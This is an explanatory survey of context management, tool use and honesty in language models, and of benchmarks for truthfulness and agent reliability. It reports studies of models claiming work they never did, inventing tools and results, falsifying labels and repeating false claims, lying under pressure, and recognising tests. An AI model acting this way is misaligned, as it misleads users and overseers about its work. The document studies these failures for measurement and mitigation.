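The first two versions used about an eighth of the context. This worked partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. The models needed no training for this, but writing the summaries takes some computation.

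A model's old replies can also mislead it. When one user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method, the model carried over a setting from the first program and introduced a bug. Huang and colleagues found problems of this kind in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, including 27 cases of the model repeating an earlier false claim. They then replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and had the model answer again. All 96 cases of the three most common problems disappeared. Some might have disappeared on any second attempt, but the result suggests that the content of the old replies caused the problems more than their length did.

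Some messages can't be answered without the model's earlier replies. If a user writes that "the second one is not working" about a list of references, the model has to see the list. A model that can't see which birthday it gave earlier may also give a different one. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a separate program to decide when to leave the old replies out. This approach kept more than 99% of the performance but used 87% of the tokens, so it saved much less than the summaries did. The study covered ordinary chat, and its findings may not apply to tool results, which a model usually can't reconstruct from the user's messages.

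### Representing each tool as a token

A model can also learn its tools during training, so that the prompt doesn't have to describe them. ToolGen, a method from 2024, adds a new token to the model's vocabulary for each tool and trains the model to write that token when it needs the tool. Describing all of the nearly 47,000 tools in the ToolBench test collection in the prompt would take about 45 million tokens, at 950 tokens each.

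*ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each tool as a short sequence of codes. With L positions and K possible codes at each position, L × K new tokens can name up to K^L tools. For example, two positions with 256 codes each require 512 new tokens and can name 65,536 tools. Tools that people often use together, such as a weather service and an air quality service, can share a code, which helps the model learn to combine them.

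Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B first to choose tools for requests, then on complete examples of tool use. On tasks that needed tools from several categories, their model succeeded 52.2% of the time, compared with 36.3% for ToolGen. On tasks that needed several tools from one category, ToolGen did slightly better, at 45.1% to 44.0%.

ToolGen and ToolWeaver train a model to store the list of tools in its weights, but this training damages the model's other abilities. Fang and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when a model predicts the next token less well. It rose from 6.3 to 104.5 with ToolGen and to 25.4 with ToolWeaver. The quality of news summaries fell much less. Developers may also have to retrain the model when they add tools, whereas a tool search needs only a new description. Fang and colleagues reran ToolGen and got tool selection scores close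 to the published ones, but ToolWeaver's results come only from its developers.

### Querying a long input through a program

A *recursive language model* keeps even the user's input outside the window. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Software stores the input as a variable in a Python program. The model sees only its length, its first few words and instructions for reading it.
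2. The model writes code that searches the input or splits it into pieces.
3. The code can call a language model on each piece and store the replies as further variables.
4. The main model sees only a short part of whatever the code prints. It writes more code until it has an answer.

Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the pieces, without training either. For comparison, they gave the input as a file to OpenCode, a coding agent that also ran on GPT-5. The table shows the scores in per cent.

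| Method | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG with pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method without calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Full recursive method | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone did badly on the first two tests partly because many of the inputs didn't fit in its context window. On these tests, the coding agent did slightly better than the recursive method, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the text in a file or variable. Calling a model on each piece made a large difference on the two OOLONG tests, where the answer depends on almost the whole input.

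The method saves space in the main model's context window, but not necessarily computation. On OOLONG, it cost an average of $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. It can also make a model worse at some tasks. On a set of long reasoning problems, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0%.

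Training helps smaller models use the method. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,000 examples of a much larger model using it. Qwen3 8B's scores on the four tests in the table improved by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

An independent reproduction had mixed results. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 once on 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, the recursive method raised DeepSeek's score from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi's from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek's 0% is misleading because the model found answers but didn't write them in the required format. On the simpler task of finding one phrase, both models scored 100% without the method, and 85% and 90% with it. DeepSeek's average time per question on that task rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. The OOLONG inputs were at most 65,536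 tokens, so the reproduction didn't test the method on the multi-million-token inputs where it is most useful.

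## Honesty about tools and their results

When software clears old tool results to save context, a model may later have to answer questions about a search it can no longer see. It can search again, admit it no longer has the results, or make something up. Tools give a model better information, but its answer may not reflect that information, and it may misreport its tool use. The table shows five ways the model can go wrong when a user asks for Kalai's birthday.

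| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool that doesn't exist | The model has no tools, but writes a call to `birthday_lookup` followed by a date | Check the call against the list of tools |
| Claiming work it never did | It says that it ran a program to search a list of birthdays | Look for the program in the log |
| Inventing a result after an error | The search fails, but it reports that several pages give 15 June | Look for the error in the log |
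| Citing a source that doesn't support the claim | It gives a date and cites a page that lists only Kalai's papers | Read the page |
| Trusting a false document | It repeats a misprinted date from a web page | Compare other sources |

A program can compare the model's message with the log to catch mentions of tools that don't exist, claims of work the model never did, and errors it ignored. A person or a judge model has to read the source to catch an unsupported citation. A false document can mislead even a model that reports everything honestly.

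### Tools that don't exist

If a model writes a tool call when it has no tools, the software may not pause it to insert a result. Since a result usually follows a call, the model is likely to write one itself. Without access to Python, Cheng and colleagues' model wrote programs and made up their output.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent or misuse tools. They chose 296 tools from areas such as transport, finance and healthcare, and for each tool wrote two requests that a model couldn't answer without it. In the missing-tool test, the prompt offered no tools, but the user asked for one by name. In the distractor test, the prompt offered only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tests was to say the necessary tool wasn't available. A judge model counted a failure if the model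 invented a tool or used the irrelevant one.

| Model | Missing-tool failures | Distractor failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same, trained to call tools without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
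| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Both trained versions of Qwen2.5 learned by reinforcement learning from the same data and rewards, but only one had to write out its reasoning first. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning accounts for most of the increase in failures. But the reasoning version also learned the tool tasks much better. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. Some of the increase may therefore come from learning to rely on tools rather than from reasoning itself.

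Reinforcement learning on school mathematics, which involved no tools, also raised both failure rates, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause. Users can switch the Qwen3 models' reasoning on or off, so comparing the two modes requires no extra training. Reasoning clearly increased failures only for the 8B model in the distractor test. In the missing-tool test, that model's failure rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, which is about four more failures in 296 requests.

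Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed that Qwen2.5 had become worse at recognising when it had no tools. After training with reasoning, its score on a test of following instructions fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a test of tool calls over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

### Claims of work that never happened

In *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, questioned an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run Python anyway. In one conversation, when the user asked for details, it claimed to have run the program on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

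The Transluce team suggested several causes. Reinforcement learning may reward confident claims that the grader can't check, and a model trained with a code tool may behave as if it still had one. The software also removed o3's reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had obtained a number, the model couldn't see what it had done and may have made up a plausible story. The team didn't train models to test these explanations.

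OpenAI reported in its 2025 system card for o3 that the model made more claims than its predecessor, o1, on questions about people, and so made both more correct claims and more false ones.

Developers can test for false reports by breaking a tool on purpose. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes giving models a task that normally requires a search while the search tool is unavailable. A model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Another test covers false reports about coding work, such as claims that the model completed an action, checked its result or is still working in the background. Sol made such false claims four times as often as Astra.

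These ratios don't show how reliable Astra is, since a tenfold difference could mean rates of 50% and 5%, or 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI also chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out an instruction that its products use to discourage it, so both models should be more honest in normal use.

A simulation of ordinary work gives a more direct estimate of how common problems are. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. This category includes overstated confidence and premature claims of success, but also conduct unrelated to honesty. OpenAI reports that deception and concealed uncertainty were among the problems that became less common.

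Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave the models a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims or withheld corrections.

A broken tool may also lead a model to suspect that it is being tested. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests at maximum effort, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

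Anthropic has also reported progress. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "dramatic reductions" in important omissions, invented inputs and misleading claims about the model's own actions. It gives no rates, so the reductions can't be compared with OpenAI's results.

### Text that doesn't contain the answer

A search can work perfectly and still return text that doesn't answer the question. Google researchers call retrieved text *sufficient* if it contains everything needed for a definite answer, and *insufficient* if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. A page that names CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient, while one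 that only explains what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient.

The CERN story is a myth, according to Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the World Wide Web there. Sufficient text can therefore be false, because it only has to settle the question. This is useful because a judge model can assess sufficiency without knowing the right answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements with human labels on 115 examples and found 93% agreement.

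They then tested how retrieved text changed the share of questions that models declined:

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Models should abstain less often when the retrieved text contains the answer, but they also answered many questions when it didn't. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without retrieved text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The second figure seems to cover only the questions with insufficient text, which may have been harder. That could explain part of the increase.

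Joren and colleagues suggest that any retrieved text, even if unhelpful, may make a model more confident. A relevant page also supplies details that a model can mistake for an answer. For example, a model searching for Kalai's birthday could pick one of the dates on a page about his papers. The models tested were all from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

A model that declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient would also lose correct answers. The leading models answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly. Often they had learned the answer in training, or had learned all but one step, which the text supplied. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right.

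### Checking the evidence before answering

Software can use a judgement about sufficiency without treating it as final. Joren and colleagues combined it with the model's own confidence to predict whether an answer was wrong, then withheld the riskiest answers. They compared this with using confidence alone at the same coverage:

- For Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers among those it gave rose by more than 10 points at some low levels of coverage.
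- For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions, it rose by more than 5 points when the system answered about 70% of them.
- For Gemma on Musique, a harder question set, the extra signal made no difference. Gemma got only 18.4% of these questions right, and its own confidence already identified most of the likely errors.

The software can also search again when the text is insufficient. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that does this. If a user asks about the server used in a project, a single search may find documents that name the server but don't give its specifications. The system breaks the question into parts and keeps searching until it has enough information to answer.

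Teaching the model itself to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. In one version, it replaced answers only where the text was insufficient. After training, the models often gave more correct answers but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral, another open model, abstained more after some versions of the training but also gave fewer correct answers.

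### Training on failed calls

A developer can remove a tool or make it return an error, then use the log to see exactly what the model should admit in its report. Checking for that admission is much easier than checking every fact in an answer. Confession training can use such cases to reward the model for an honest account, whether or not it completed the task.

Yin and colleagues tried direct preference optimization on the Qwen2.5 model that had learned to reason before calling tools. They used two kinds of pairs:

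- When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred response admitted this, and the rejected response invented the tool and its output.
- When the tool was available, the preferred response called it, and the rejected response made excuses for not answering.

Without the second kind, the model could do well by claiming that every tool was missing. The table also shows the effect of a prompt telling the model not to use tools it didn't have.

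| Model | Missing-tool failures | Distractor failures | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With the added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction hardly helped. Preference training reversed a little over 60% of the increase in failures but also about half of the gain on tool tasks. Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable, but they tested only one model and two remedies. They didn't try including cases with missing tools in the reinforcement learning, where the model could learn both to use tools and to report when they were missing.

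### Rewards that depend on confidence and answerability

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models when to answer from retrieved text. It builds on TruthRL, which gives every wrong answer the same penalty and every abstention the same reward. CalibraRL instead penalises confident errors more heavily and rewards an abstention more when the model's other attempts at the question were mostly wrong.

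For an answer with confidence c, the rewards are

right answer: 1 − ½(1 − c)²

wrong answer: −1 − ½c²

The squared terms come from the Brier score. Here c is the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, not a number written in its output. A wrong answer scores −1.32 at 80% confidence and −1.08 at 40%. Since no wrong answer can score above −1, the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with low confidence.

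The reward for abstaining depends on the group of attempts that the model makes at each question. From the right and wrong answers in the group, the training program estimates the probability q that the model would be right less than half the time if it answered. An abstention then earns

½(2q − 1)

The program starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates this with each answer. For a group of eight attempts, the formula gives these rewards:

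| Attempts in the group | q | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong, 1 right, 2 abstentions | 94% | +0.44 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | 75% | +0.25 |
| 8 abstentions | 50% | 0 |
| 1 wrong, 5 right, 2 abstentions | 6% | −0.44 |

One wrong answer alone is weak evidence that the question is too hard, so it raises the reward for abstaining less than five wrong answers and one right one do. As in TruthRL, the model learns nothing from a group made up only of abstentions. Because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, the size of the reward for abstaining matters mainly when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

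### CalibraRL compared with TruthRL

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with both methods. They gave every model the same five Wikipedia passages for each question, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well a model searches. The averages below are calculated from the paper's scores on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

| Method | Llama correct | Llama wrong | Llama declined | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen declined |
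|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

Retrieval didn't stop the models from guessing when only correct answers earned a reward.

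Qwen gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones when trained with CalibraRL than with TruthRL. Llama gave about six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about six fewer correct ones. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a score they call truthfulness, which counts abstentions as successes. Llama's score rose from 79.7% to 85.8%, but a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

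Average accuracy on the questions the models answered rose from 64.6% to 68.7% for Llama and from 60.3% to 65.2% for Qwen. Both changes to the reward seem to contribute, since removing either one lowered this accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

After training, the models' token probabilities were also a better guide to whether their answers were right. Expected calibration error fell by 30.8% on average, though it was still about 0.34 on HotpotQA. Part of this improvement may come from the models declining difficult questions, because the measure covers only the questions they answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models' calibration with that of the untrained models but not with TruthRL's, so it isn't clear how much the new reward added.

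Caution learned on one question set didn't always suit another. After training on TriviaQA, Llama gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. Changing the accuracy threshold in the abstention reward from 50% to 25% or 75% had inconsistent effects, so developers can't rely on the threshold to control how cautious the model becomes.

### Rewarding only supported answers

CalibraRL rewards a correct answer whether or not the retrieved passages support it. A model that reads the uninformative page about 404 errors and answers "CERN" earns the full reward if the answer key says CERN. If it also cites that page, the reward doesn't penalise the false citation.

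A stricter reward could require both a correct answer and a passage that supports it, and a sufficiency judge could do part of the checking. Rashtchian and Juan suggest studying how information about the quality of retrieved text could improve training. But the stricter reward would discourage the many correct answers that models give when the text is insufficient. To keep those answers, a developer could also reward the model for saying that an answer comes from memory, as long as it doesn't cite a page that lacks the information.

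The judge would need regular checks, because it would sometimes mistake a relevant page for one that supports the claim, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to exploit those mistakes. A false page would also pass if the answer key contained the same error, as the CERN example shows. Catching that would require training the model on questions where sources disagree and rewarding it for reporting the disagreement.

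## How truthfulness, honesty, reliability and tool use are measured

An error in an answer key distorts tests as well as training, because a model loses points for giving the right answer. Even with a perfect key, a score depends on which questions evaluators ask, what earns credit and how they combine the results.

### Factual questions and abstention

TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, uses questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Larger models did worse at first because they repeated the misconceptions more often. As Ren and colleagues recount, even larger models later reversed that trend, so a high score came to reflect general ability. A high score doesn't show whether a model says what it believes, although developers have sometimes presented such results as evidence of honesty.

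SimpleQA reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so evaluators have to combine three numbers to rank models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, proposed a way to do this. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The test has two main measures besides accuracy:

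net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The table applies them to two invented models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 45 |
| Wrong | 37 | 15 |
| Abstained | 6 | 40 |
| Net score | 20 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 37/43 = 86% | 15/55 = 27% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 37/94 = 39% | 15/60 = 25% |

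Model B ranks higher although it gets 12 fewer questions right. This ranking depends on the penalty of one point per error, which Kalai and colleagues propose for a threshold of 50%. If the penalty were less than about 0.55 points, Model A would rank first.

Model A's hallucination rate of 86% means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time, not that 86% of all its answers were false. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, and a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

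Current models show the same pattern as the invented ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score in early November 2026, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% right, but its net score implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

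These scores are much higher than a year earlier. In November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The real improvement is probably larger, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even in the first results, the most accurate model, Grok 4, ranked below Claude overall because Claude hallucinated less (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

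Kalai and colleagues wanted influential benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses, and AA-Omniscience now counts towards a widely cited ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on the benchmark makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. With these weights, Model A would earn 6.4 of the 15 available points and the more cautious Model B would earn 8.1. A model that declined every question would still get 5 points, only 1.4 fewer than Model A.

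### Scoring every option

These measures consider only the answer that a model gives. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposed a score that uses the probability the model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know":

score = (probability of the right answer − total probability of the wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

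The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that is certain to abstain gets 0. In one of Burns's examples, two models each give the right answer a probability of 40%, which makes it their most probable answer, so ordinary accuracy would count both as right. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12.

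Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks to this score and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model scored only 0.19 on its strongest benchmark, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

Evaluators can give wrong answers more weight to demand more confidence. With a weight of 3, for example, answering beats abstaining only above 75%, just as in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. (Burns's formal definition doesn't allow this, since it requires the weight on wrong answers to be no larger than the weight on right ones, but a later part of the paper recommends it.)

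The score would be a poor target for training, however, because it rewards exaggerated confidence. Suppose a model thinks option A is 60% likely to be right and option B 40%. If it reports these probabilities, it scores 0.2 when A is right and −0.2 when B is right, for an average of 0.04. If it puts 100% on A instead, it averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Under the Brier score, it would do best by reporting 60%. A model that claims certainty when it is only 60% sure is hardly trustworthy, though Burns says the new score is meant to capture trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities.

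### Whether a model contradicts its own beliefs

None of these tests can distinguish a lie from a mistake. MASK, the benchmark on which Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but less honest, is designed to do so by comparing what a model says under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. One of its propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A judge model identifies which version of the proposition each reply supports, and a program compares the results. The outcome is classed as honest, as a lie, or in a third category for evasive replies and cases in which the model has no stable belief.

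Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard, uses 500 private examples of six kinds:

| Kind of example | Share |
|---|---|
| The prompt tells the model a fact privately and encourages it to mislead the user | 27.0% |
| The situation gives it a reason to deny a well-known fact | 20.6% |
| A user asks it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods | 20.6% |
| A user asks for disinformation | 12.4% |
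| It has already stated a falsehood and can stand by it | 11.0% |
| It has a reason to invent or change a statistic | 8.4% |

Whether all of these replies are lies depends on the definition. A third of the examples ask the model to continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. Anthropic's definition of honesty doesn't apply to text that the model and the user both know isn't the model's own view, so many of these replies wouldn't count as lies under it. Ren and colleagues count them as lies because the text could deceive later readers. The test doesn't measure lies of omission.

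The ranking's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasion counts as much as telling the truth. A model that always evaded would score 100%. In Ren and colleagues' original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%, but no model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases.

When a reader raised a similar objection online, Ren and colleagues replied that an appendix gives an alternative score, which excludes cases without a stable belief but still counts evasions. They didn't use it as the main score because it would drop different examples for each model, which might make comparisons unfair. The choice matters because evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25 to 35% of replies.

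In late October 2026, the highest honesty score on the leaderboard was 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3%, while many models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between 40% and 60%. Models can therefore avoid lying under this kind of pressure, though the score doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from evasion. The contributors wrote the prompts to get models from 2024 to lie, so newer models may lie in situations that the test doesn't include.

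### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that is truthful on average may still fail on a given attempt. Evaluators who give a model k attempts at the same task can report how often at least one succeeds (*pass@k*) or how often all of them do (*pass^k*). The table shows both for eight attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
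|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

Pass@k suits work that someone can check cheaply, such as a program with tests, since the user can discard the failures. Pass^k suits a customer service agent, which usually gets one try with each customer. (An *agent* here is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools.)

*τ-Bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. In its simulated shop and airline, an agent follows company rules and uses tools to handle requests from a customer played by another language model. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed all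 eight attempts only about 2% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others only rarely. A developer who can tell these tasks apart could give the agent only those it completes reliably.

### Reliability beyond accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. The Princeton team tested 15 models on GAIA, which consists of research tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They gave each agent five attempts per task and scored four properties from 0 to 1:

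- *Consistency*: whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- *Robustness*: how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability*: how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success, measured as 1 minus the Brier score.
- *Safety*: how often the agent breaks rules, such as charging the wrong amount, and how serious the consequences are.

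The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five, 0.36 if it succeeds on four, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 unless all five attempts had the same outcome, until four readers independently pointed out the mistake. With only five attempts, chance still produces some lopsided results, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 when it should score 0.

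The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose steadily. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Results also differ between benchmarks. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 scored 62.8% for accuracy and 0.61 for consistency on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other.

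Agents handled broken tools better than reworded requests. When one in five tool calls failed, 11 of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their accuracy. When the instructions were reworded but meant the same thing, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

Rabanser and colleagues intended these measures to be independent of accuracy, but only partly succeeded. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. But an agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so that score can rise without the agent getting any better at judging its own performance.

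For example, the most accurate agent completed 80% of tasks and scored 0.81 for predictability, but it would have scored about 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence on every task. Its AUROC was 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished successes from failures. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the overall one. But they come from only one agent program per benchmark, and the newest models tested are from mid-2026.

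### How long a task a model can finish

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. The 80% horizon applies a stricter standard, so it is shorter. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time tasks get twice as long:

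| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 minutes | 96 to 1 | 99% |

This hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. A user who needs 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks of about five minutes or less. If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, both horizons grow at the same rate, and the 80% horizon stays a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

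A time horizon is also an average over different tasks. A model that completes half of the eight-hour tasks every time has the same 50% horizon as one that completes each of them half the time, but the first model has a much higher pass^k.

### Tests of tool use

The simplest tests of *function calling*, or tool calling, give a model a request and a list of tools, then compare the call it writes with a correct one. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model should choose the weather tool and supply "Paris" as the city. A program can check this quickly, but it may reject a different call that would have worked just as well. The test also ends before the model reads the result, so it doesn't measure whether the model reports it correctly.

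Testing when a model should call a tool takes more work, because evaluators must first find out what the model can do without one. They can then count missing calls on questions where it needs the tool and needless calls on questions where it doesn't. Both counts are necessary because a model can get a perfect score on one of them by always calling the tool or never calling it. Zeng and colleagues followed this approach in their experiments with Python.

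τ-bench tests whole conversations. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, for example with one flight cancelled and the right refund issued. This allows the agent to reach the goal in its own way. But when the correct response is to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing also leaves the database in the right state. The comparison doesn't reveal whether the agent described its actions truthfully either.

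τ-bench has had two successors, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. In 2025, τ²-bench added telecom support tasks, in which the customer also has to operate a device. In March 2026, τ³-bench corrected earlier tasks and added spoken conversations and banking tasks. The telecom tasks are now too easy to distinguish the best models, since Artificial Analysis reports top scores of 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%.

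In the banking tasks, an agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents and then make several tool calls. Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December 2026 but completed only 51.3% of the tasks, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Searching through documents therefore still seems difficult even for models that handle ordinary customer service well, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

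Results on longer tasks are similar. On Agents' Last Exam v1.1, a test of knowledge work with tools, Snorkel AI reports that Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6%. Snorkel AI also gives each model an average score, presumably with credit for partly finished work, and Carbon's was 77.4%. The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol completed slightly more tasks than MiniMax M3.1 Flash (30.3% against 29.5%), but its average score was about ten points lower (48.4% against 58.9%). Partial credit is useful if a person will finish the work, but not if the agent's output goes straight to a customer.

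### Faulty answer keys and judges

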